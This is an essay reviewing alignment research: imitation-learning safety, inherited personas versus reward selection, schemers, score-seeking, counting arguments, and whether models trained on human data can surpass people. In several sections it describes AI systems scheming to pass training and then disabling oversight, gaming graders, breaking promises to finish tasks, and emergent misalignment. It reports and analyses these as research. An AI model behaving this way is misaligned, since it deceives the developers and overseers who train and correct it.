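David Silver and Richard Sutton, who research reinforcement learning, also think that relying on human data limits how capable AI can become. In their 2025 paper "The Era of Experience", they welcome systems that learn from the outcomes of their own actions. Byrnes agrees that this kind of learning would provide the extra ability, but thinks their proposal has an unsolved alignment problem because the obvious ways of making such systems less ruthless won't work. The disagreement is about whether developers can specify outcomes that are safe to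 pursue.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay from late 2023, also predicts that AI performance on many tasks will start levelling off around human level. It argues that knowledge is the limit, and that more text doesn't necessarily add knowledge. For example, a physics student who reached the frontier of her field after 20 textbooks wouldn't gain a superhuman understanding by reading another 180, because they would mostly repeat what she already knew.

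The textbook example probably underestimates what a better reader could find. Brahe's tables contained evidence for elliptical orbits that he never noticed. The essay's point about unrecorded knowledge is stronger. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament, and he could not have replaced those trials with reading. Unlike a chess program, which can work out the consequences of a move from the rules, an inventor usually has to build something and see if it works.

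This limits how quickly an AI could gain new knowledge more than how much it could eventually gain. Understanding AI accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. The essay mainly disputes that one system would do so fast enough to take over the world, partly because so much useful knowledge is private and scattered among companies. An AI that runs its own experiments would learn from outcomes, as Silver and Sutton want, but it would still have to wait for the results.

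### Why a pure imitator might be safe

If ruthlessness comes from pursuing outcomes, a system that only imitates people should be much less dangerous. Cohen and Hutter defend this conclusion in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and an AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human.

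Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the whole for its own ends. In one of these, Yudkowsky argues that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that the planner could decide to seize power. They reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. If the imitator simulates someone planning to buy computer parts, the simulated plan may include sending emails, but the argument doesn't show that the imitator would send them.

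Another argument is that a hidden planner could imitate people well during training to protect itself, then pursue its own goal once deployed. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner's only contribution to the predictions would be to approve whatever the imitating part produced. A constant "yes" would do that equally well, so training would tend to repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture.

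Their main argument depends on the imitation being accurate. For any situation s and any kind of action A,

chance that the imitator does A in s ≤ chance that the person does A in s + d(s)

where d(s) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of actions. If d(s) is close to zero, the imitator is about as safe as the person. Small differences can add up, though. An imitator with a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something the person would never do has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 1,000 steps. Occasional slips of this kind wouldn't amount to a takeover, which would need a long series of actions that fit together. A consistent departure from human behaviour in some unfamiliar situation is more worrying.

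A low training loss doesn't rule that out, since d(s) could still be large in a situation that training never sampled. No one has ever had total control over humanity, which supports Cohen and Hutter's argument but also means there is no record of how a person with that opportunity would behave. *Foom & Doom 2* gives reasons for doubt about unfamiliar situations, including prompts that get models to ignore their usual limits and death threats from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data, so a model can imitate the text well without imitating a person well.

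The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to imitate, which excludes assistants that have had reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter think that sufficiently capable long-term planners could plausibly cause human extinction, and they want regulators to restrict such planners while treating imitators more lightly. Even if a system imitated one person perfectly, we wouldn't know what millions of copies would do after centuries in Byrnes's box, since no group of people has ever lived that way.

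## Two accounts of what fills the gaps training leaves

Current AI assistants aren't pure imitators, but Yudkowsky's point that different aims can lead to the same outputs in training applies to them too. A coding assistant that passes every test may be imitating a conscientious programmer, or it may be working out what the tests check and aiming for that. It may also have some other aim, and pass the tests because passing keeps it in use.

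The same problem occurs in much simpler systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray rather than the signs of disease.

There are two main accounts of which internal pattern results. The inheritance account is that the model falls back on a character it learned from human text. The selection account is that training strengthens whichever patterns earn the most reward, including patterns no human character would have.

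### A character inherited from the training text

The best-known version of the inheritance account is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2026. Despite its name, it is not a version of the selection account. To predict a story well, a model has to represent what the characters believe and want. In their example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. Pre-training therefore gives a model a large stock of characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant, and its traits largely explain how the system behaves in situations its training didn't cover.

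The account comes with a rule for predicting what training will do. Given a prompt and the answer that training rewards, ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strictest form, the rule treats training as evidence about who is speaking:

new weight on a character ∝ old weight × chance that this character would give the answer

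For example, suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to a malicious programmer and 99% to an honest one. The malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of their programs, and the honest one in 1%. Training on one insecure program raises the probability of the malicious programmer to 34%, and training on a second raises it to 96%.

This would explain emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and the models began to talk about harming people and taking over the world. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training no longer had this broad effect. An honest programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. The account explains both why the bad behaviour spread and why changing the prompts prevented this. That seems to be its strongest support, although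 Marks and colleagues were explaining known results.

Models can also pick up traits without being trained on examples of them. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Some odd behaviour is easier to explain as inherited from pretraining than as something developers rewarded. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that particular goal. But the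 prompt called for a secret goal, so the example shows where the model found one, not whether it already had one.

Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that models inherit behaviour from pre-training. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that became more active after training had caused emergent misalignment. Strengthening this feature increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found that the direction separating the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret, which would make inheritance look more complete than it is.

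If the account is right, dangerous behaviour should have recognisable causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and auditors could look for the internal representations of those traits. How developers get a result should also matter, because a model trained to claim that it doesn't know its confidential instructions should become more willing to lie in general than one trained to say it can't reveal them. Stories about AI in the training text should affect the model's behaviour too. One study found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

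### How much the inherited character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model is only a simulator, and any pursuit of goals belongs to the character it simulates. At the other, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant when doing so serves those goals. They also describe a position in between, in which training adds a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, a model might be able to play one character who knows events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to the less informed character whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would be lying, but the system would still be withholding information it has.

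Post-training seems to change more than what the Assistant says. In one experiment, a user's message promised a harmless dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may be affecting other text, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

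The main open question is what much heavier reinforcement learning would do. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect inheritance to dominate. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, and reusing a character is a simpler way to fit the training than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But networks starting from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character to inherit. The evidence on the first reason is mixed. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in their pre-training text, while small models trained on hard chess puzzles did seem to acquire new abilities.

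Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, and they think unfamiliar work, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data, might weaken the second. They hadn't found their account a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, though this is the impression of people who know the systems well and they didn't measure it. New training text also describes earlier AI assistants, which gives later models a closer character to copy and so works against any weakening of the account.

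### Patterns that cause their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025. It starts from the training process instead of the text. A cognitive pattern, meaning any internal way of choosing actions, gains influence to the extent that its own actions cause training to select it. The relevant consequences form a chain:

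action → result of the task → score → update that strengthens the pattern → influence in deployment → ends that influence can serve

Suppose the task is to repair a payroll program, and the grader runs a set of tests. A pattern that aims at the intended result, the second link in the chain, repairs the program because its goal is a working program. The tests pass, and the update strengthens the pattern as a side effect. A pattern that aims at the score, the next link, considers what the grader will check and repairs the program in order to pass. A schemer aims at the far end of the chain. It has a long-term goal, perhaps unrelated to payroll, and repairs the program so that training will keep it and it can act on that goal later.

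All three patterns produce the same repair and get the same update. "Wanting" only describes what the choice depends on. If the grader began to reward something else, the other two patterns would produce something different, but the first would not.

In deployment, a model with the first pattern should keep repairing programs when nobody is grading. A score-seeker's behaviour is hard to predict when there is no score. It might do what a good grader would reward, and so behave well. The schemer has an opportunity it lacked in training, and might use it to disable oversight or influence how developers train later models.

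The three patterns tie only if the tests are accurate. If a program can pass by returning memorised answers, a pattern that makes only real repairs will sometimes score lower and be reinforced less. A clarification published in 2026 therefore replaces that pattern with the kludge, a collection of aims that happen to fit the training tasks, such as memorising test answers and flattering users. The clarification's author, who also worked on the original model, thinks people pay too little attention to which pattern causes cheating. A capable score-seeker would look for new ways to get its score as they became available. A kludge that cheats on familiar tests probably wouldn't carry out a competent plan of a kind it had never encountered.

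The author also regretted not stressing what the model leaves out. The biggest omission is reflection. A system may reason about its own aims and revise them, and this could be the main source of its motives. The model also leaves out culture, which explains much of the human motivation that selection among our ancestors doesn't. Current systems tend to lose coherence in very long contexts, but with better memory, communication and continual learning, their motives could keep changing after training ends. The chain therefore explains which patterns have influence at the end of training much better than it explains what those patterns later become.

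### The starting mix breaks ties

Selection has no preference between patterns that score equally well. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work out what happens to them in a simple case. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed patterns, in which pattern i produces a share wᵢ of the behaviour and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. The shares come from adjustable numbers ηᵢ, and R is the average reward of the whole mixture:

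wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ)

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Patterns that earn less than the best one fade towards zero. For two patterns A and B that both earn the best reward r,

rate of change of ln(w_A / w_B) = (w_A − w_B)(r − R)

If A starts out more common, the right-hand side is positive as long as some worse pattern keeps R below r. A's lead therefore grows, even though A is no better than B.

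Suppose 6% of a model's attempts come from a well-intentioned pattern and 4% from a badly intentioned one, and both always succeed. The other 90% come from a pattern that always fails. By the time the failing pattern is down to 1%, the equations give the well-intentioned pattern about 91% and the badly intentioned one about 8%. If the starting shares are swapped, the badly intentioned pattern gets about 91% instead, with exactly the same rewards throughout training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, reports simulations of this kind, in which runs had indistinguishable training curves but behaved differently in situations outside training.

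This suggests that the two accounts partly explain different things. Inheritance supplies the starting shares, and selection acts on them. But the growing lead depends on how the equations represent the shares. If each share grew in proportion to its advantage over the average, the ratio of 6 to 4 would never change. Geodesic also found that, with small batches of attempts, luck in the first few steps could decide which pattern won when patterns started with equal shares.

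A good start protects much less when cheating earns more than honest work. In another simulation, honest work earns 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare at the start, the model learns honest work first, but with enough further training it learns to cheat.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a mixture into a language model with a billion parameters, training it to answer either as Alice, who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, or as Bob, who does the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, accuracy there rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions labelled B, but training had selected Alice, who refuses them. This confirms that training can select whole patterns in a real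 network, though the researchers had put those patterns there, and Alice scored higher than Bob in training rather than tying with him.

### When general score-seeking beats particular habits

A model doesn't need to think about rewards to earn them, since in principle it could memorise a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when explicit score-seeking would win anyway. It sorts attempts into those that reason about how to get the reward and act on that reasoning, and those that rely on habits suited to one environment, meaning one kind of training task. In a single environment,

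expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·h

Here p is the share of attempts that seek the score, s is their average reward, and h is the average reward of the habitual attempts. The toy model represents each quantity by its log-odds, which training can move freely up or down. Plain gradient ascent on the expected reward moves them at these rates:

log-odds of p: p(1 − p)(s − h)

log-odds of s: a·p·s(1 − s)

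log-odds of h: b·(1 − p)·h(1 − h)

The constants a and b, called learnabilities, set how fast each skill improves with practice. Both kinds of attempt can eventually reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on which improves first.

Suppose score-seeking appears in 1% of attempts and earns 0.6, habits earn 0.3, and both learnabilities are 1. Then p rises at a rate of about 0.003, s at 0.002 and h at 0.21. Because nearly all attempts use habits, habits improve about 70 times as fast as score-seeking spreads. Once habits earn as much as score-seeking, s − h is zero and score-seeking no longer has an advantage.

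Training on more environments can reverse this. If there are N identical environments and learning in one carries over to each of the others with strength c, the rate of learning is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)c. Thinking about the grader may help on almost any task, so it may carry over more than a trick that may only help with one kind of puzzle. If there are 100 environments, and score-seeking carries over fully while habits don't carry over at all, the rate for p rises from 0.003 to 0.3, which is faster than the habits improve.

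The main result is that the rarer score-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs before it takes over. The relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying kinds showed the same trend, provided that score-seeking had an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as well as habits did.

Nobody has tested these equations on a language model's training, and *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic: every attempt is one type or the other, transfer adds up linearly, and getting better at habitual attempts does nothing for score-seeking ones. In practice, a score-seeking attempt to write code that passes still requires knowing how to program. Letting score-seeking attempts use skills learned from habitual ones would help score-seeking spread, but a commenter pointed out that if score-seeking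 always depends on those skills, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile.

A larger problem is that the toy model only compares a general pattern with narrow ones. Another commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking a score. A general habit of doing what the user asked could also transfer widely without score-seeking. The equations give a reason to expect varied training to favour general patterns, but they don't show that score-seeking would beat an equally general honest pattern.

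### Counting the patterns that fit

An older argument is an attempt to predict the outcome by counting the possible models that would score well. In the version given by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well would help with nearly all of them. More of the high-scoring models are therefore schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to find one. The broader version is that most patterns that fit the training data aren't the one the developers intended.

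Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. By the same reasoning, neural networks should memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, because far more functions do that than learn the real rule. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Since there are 19,999 possible answers, a function drawn at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 tries. The trained network nevertheless generalised to new problems.

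Training can reach bad solutions. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training images almost perfectly but do little better than chance on new ones, often with parameters close to those of good networks. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5% accuracy on new images, so its result is clearly not a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data.

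Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A later essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. Picking a chord or an AI goal "at random" has no definite meaning until we know how the choice is made.

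Critics of the parody answer that engineers had already worked hard to stop networks from overfitting, and that success on a solved problem is little evidence about one for which nobody has a method. Overfitting also shows up as soon as someone tries new problems of the same kind, so developers can notice it and change the method, but a schemer would pass those problems too. The addition example shows that training strongly favours some solutions, but not that it favours the intended aim over another aim with the same results on every test.

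Belrose and Pope would reject that last distinction. They think a goal is only a convenient description of behaviour, and compare the problem to asking whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Evolution only had to produce frogs that ate well in the places frogs live, and in their view training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they're likely to meet. This is a good answer as long as those situations resemble the ones in training. But if someone starts throwing black pellets, the distinction matters, because a frog that aims at small black dots will snap at them.

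Under the later essay, a commenter argued that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of nearly any space of goals we might choose, unless we built in a lot of specific information. The essay's author replied that the same reasoning would make legs very unlikely, because most sets of DNA that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would produce a legless blob. Yet evolution produces legs quite easily. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that it deserves less weight the further it is from how training works.

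That seems about right. In the equations above, a pattern's prospects depend on its starting share and its reward. The number of possible schemers matters only if it makes scheming more common at the start, and no one has shown that it does.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, have tested whether models follow the grader or the people they work for. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure was

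gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when users prefer it

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap. The researchers conveyed the grader's preference through documents because a model that reads about it in a prompt may recognise a test. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

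They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while results from comparisons that left the grader out changed little.

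We would expect this rise under the selection account, and it's hard to explain if post-training only brings out a helpful character. A defender of the inheritance account could answer that training picked out a different human character, such as a student who studies only for the exam. The results also cover mainly coding, and the test can't distinguish a model that pursues the score for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal. To tell these apart, researchers would have to observe a model that believed its score could no longer affect what happened to it.

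Varying the training would be more informative. *Physics of RL* predicts that score-seeking will increase with the number of different environments when the total amount of training stays the same. That result would support selection, as would finding that models with very different initial characters became alike after long training on the same tasks. If the models instead stayed different in situations that training never covered, that would favour inheritance.

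Geodesic suggests a small version of the second experiment. Researchers would first teach a model a harmless quirk, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, then train it on coding and see whether the quirk persists. A quirk that doesn't affect the reward can't distinguish the two accounts, because it could persist under either. One that slightly lowers the reward would be a better test, since selection should remove it given enough training, however common it was at the start.

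## Can a system trained to predict people outperform them?

Models passed ordinary people at next-token prediction years ago. Shlegeris and colleagues ran a guessing game in 2022 that counted only whether a player's best guess was right, so they also set up a second game to estimate people's loss.

People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked them to compare two at a time. Each round showed a passage and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Players said how likely each candidate was, choosing from eleven options between 1% and 99%. Enough of these comparisons give a probability for the true token. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, a player who thought the true one was twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third would be giving it a probability of 1 / (1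 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. For the full vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum in the denominator from a sample of likely tokens. Fifty-four people took part, and their estimated loss was higher than GPT-2 small's.

Part of that gap probably comes from the game itself, because some players found the scoring hard to understand and people are bad at stating probabilities that match how often they are right. Still, the result is better evidence than the often-cited earlier estimate that put humans ahead of GPT-3, at about 2.5 nats per word against 3.0. That estimate came from fitting a curve to much weaker models and extrapolating far beyond them.

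Winning this game doesn't show that a model is better at anything else, because the average counts every token equally. Suppose a model beats a person by 0.5 nats on the 20% of tokens where it helps to know names and stock phrases, and the person beats the model by 2 nats on the 1% where it helps to follow an argument. Averaged over all tokens, the model gains 0.1 nats and the person gains 0.02, so the model wins easily, even if only the person could have written the argument. When the study came out, some people did better than language models on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

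### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Chess is a better test, because a player's rating measures skill at the game itself. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The models learned to predict each game as text, one character at a time, and were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three of its weaker levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

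The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest outputs when it generates text:

new probability of a move ∝ (predicted probability)^(1/temperature)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to a player making that move. At 0.001, it almost always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at 0.001, and they surpassed their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass its cap.

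Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player, provided that all the players are equally likely to have moved in any given position. A perfect predictor then reproduces the average of the players, so

model's average score = (1/k) × (sum of the k players' average scores) ≤ best player's average score

The lowest possible loss therefore gives only average play. The improvement comes from how people use the model after training, by having it choose the most common move instead of a typical one. This works like a vote among the players, and whether voting helps depends on how they go wrong:

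| How the players choose | Right moves when sampling at temperature 1 | Right moves when always choosing the most common |
|---|---|---|
| In every position, 70% are right and the rest split evenly among six wrong moves | 70% | 100% |
| In every position, 20% are right and the rest split evenly among 16 wrong moves | 20% | 100% |
| All are right in 70% of positions and make the same mistake in the others | 70% | 70% |
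| In every position, 40% are right and 60% make the same mistake | 40% | 0% |

If players make different errors, the right move can win the vote even when most of them miss it. If they all make the same error, voting doesn't correct it, and if only a majority makes it, voting makes the play worse.

Avoiding scattered blunders seems to explain much of the improvement in the chess models. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played against Stockfish's weakest level, using full-strength Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain was over five percentage points in some positions, which is consistent with the lower temperature helping mainly by preventing occasional serious mistakes.

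Their explanation for why the model capped at 1500 didn't improve is that stronger players make less varied errors. A player rated 1000 may play like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but the difference between 1500 and 2000 is more than noise. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the choice of moves became less varied as the cap rose. But most middle-game positions occur only once, so the measurement left out much of the game. Another possible explanation is that 1500 might be about as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board, since both models that improved stopped near that rating. Training larger models on the same games would help to separate these explanations.

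The commenter titotal had predicted that a model trained on human games would learn to play like a human. These models did, in the sense that they played like a group of humans voting on each move, which can play better than any of its members. This result also supports a more modest claim in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that an AI could surpass people by using the same skills with fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

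### Combining what different people know

The proof about sampling assumes that every player is equally likely to have moved in any position. People who write text mostly choose their own subjects, which gives a predictor another way to beat them. If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, each scores 60% on a test divided equally between the fields. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that imitates the mixture scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, even at a temperature of 1. If each wrote half of the text on each subject, the model would score 60%, the same as they do.

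In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which is the voting effect in the chess models, and from skill generalisation, in which a model combines facts that no single source knew together. To test all three, they invented a world of fictional people, places and relations, so that a pretrained model couldn't already know the facts. Simulated experts, each with their own mix of true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained models on the paragraphs, then had them complete sentences about the world's facts.

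In the denoising experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. After training on text from 100 such experts, GPT-2 completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. This is an easy case because the errors were independent, while real people often share misconceptions.

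To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert more knowledge of some areas than others. They also varied how far experts kept to what they knew:

chance of writing about a fact = α × (expert's accuracy in that area) + (1 − α)

An expert who is right 5% of the time in some area mentions 5% of the facts that come up there when α = 1, but 24% when α = 0.8, so at the lower α a much larger share of the text comes from people who don't know the subject. GPT-2's accuracy improved as α rose. With enough experts and a high α, it got nearly every fact right, even when each expert knew only 1% of them. A model trained on many people's writing can therefore get more facts right than any one of them, as long as people write mostly about what they understand.

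Generalisation was much harder. If one expert knows the country where someone was born and another knows that country's capital, neither alone can name the capital of the person's birth country. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and taught it the question format with 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both facts. On questions that needed facts from two experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from which names tend to appear together. Rephrasing the paragraphs in varied ways raised the score to 37%. The model knew the separate facts and got nearly all of them right when asked directly.

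Letting the model write out the middle step raised its accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because once the model has named the country, it needs only one expert's fact at a time. For a model that can reason in writing, this result may matter more than the weak one without the written step. But combining two recorded facts still falls far short of finding a law that nobody has written down, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover discovering new skills.

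### How much a rare inference lowers the loss

The predictor argument does cover discovery. It holds that training rewards inferences that none of the writers made, such as finding Kepler's ellipses in Brahe's tables. Even if that is right, the reward may be tiny. Suppose one token in a million needs a superhuman inference, and making the inference would save 5 nats on that token:

5 nats × 1/1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats per token on average

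Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor for the loss and measured average losses at 14 million and 9.7 billion parameters. A power law through those two points implies that the gap above the floor shrinks roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.23. At about four bytes per token, adding 400,000 parameters to the larger model would then lower its loss by the same 0.000005 nats per token. If learning the inference takes more than about 400,000 parameters, using them to predict ordinary text instead would lower the loss of a model that size further.

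Returns on ordinary text diminish as a model grows, so rare inferences become relatively more valuable. If the same curve held up to a trillion parameters, the break-even point would rise to about 120 million. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points and attributes the whole improvement to size, although larger models usually also train on more data. Still, it suggests that a skill too rare to be worth learning at one size can become worth learning at a larger one.

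*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. Researchers inserted short artificial tasks, which were unlikely to occur otherwise, into ordinary pre-training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Increasing either model size or task frequency also led to more internal features relevant to the task.

The average loss is a poor guide to whether this kind of learning is happening. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden improvements on individual tokens, and that models learn rare tokens much later than common ones. The average can also fall while predictions of rare words get worse. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), giving a model with 85 million parameters a larger vocabulary lowered its loss on the 2,500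 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest. Overall loss fell because the frequent words dominate the average.

A small average gain doesn't mean each update is weak. Over 10 trillion tokens of training, a model would encounter 10 million of these one-in-a-million tokens, and each would have a high loss and push the model's parameters strongly. These pushes add up if the tokens all require the same skill, but if they are unrelated puzzles, learning to solve one doesn't help with the next. Training can also undo progress between encounters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks parameters, harms rare tokens more than common ones. It also cites a study by Merullo and colleagues in which models formed a simple internal representation of a factual relation only after the paired names had appeared together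 often enough.

All this evidence is about rare material, not superhuman inferences. A difficult inference may be harder to learn than a rare word if partly learning it brings no benefit, as with reversing a hash, but easier if its parts are useful elsewhere. A method of reasoning that reduces the loss by 0.001 nats on one token in a hundred lowers the average by 0.00001 nats, twice as much as the rare inference does. The model could therefore learn the method from common text and later use it on the rare problem. Developers can also make the relevant problems more common in the data. At one token in a thousand, the same 5-nat improvement would lower the average loss by 0.005 nats.

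### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment close to the Brahe example. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the model had to predict what came next. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets didn't move.

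The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which

force ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. They trained the model further to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and none of them was Newton's. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

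That method had an advantage over the transformer, which could barely work out a planet's mass from its positions because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the model two true force values from each test system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search still returned the wrong formula.

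The choice of training data matters more for the Brahe example. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so each planet followed an exact ellipse. Kepler's laws predict that motion perfectly, and a model that had learned them couldn't have lowered its loss by learning about gravity. Kepler's ellipses also fitted Brahe's naked-eye measurements well, so training on his journal would strongly reward a model for finding the ellipses but give it little extra reward for finding Newton's law. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that such training would reward whatever worked out how the planets move. The experiment is compatible with that claim, but it shows that a model can predict extremely well without learning the deeper law.

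The same study found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal moves next. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The model had learned enough about the board to predict the next move. Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. When trained to say which colour had more tiles, a pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random parameters.

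Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the original model failed on orbits. They first attributed the failure to the way the model received positions. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 separate tokens, and the model started with no information about which tokens represented neighbouring positions and never fully learned it. They gave their own models coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

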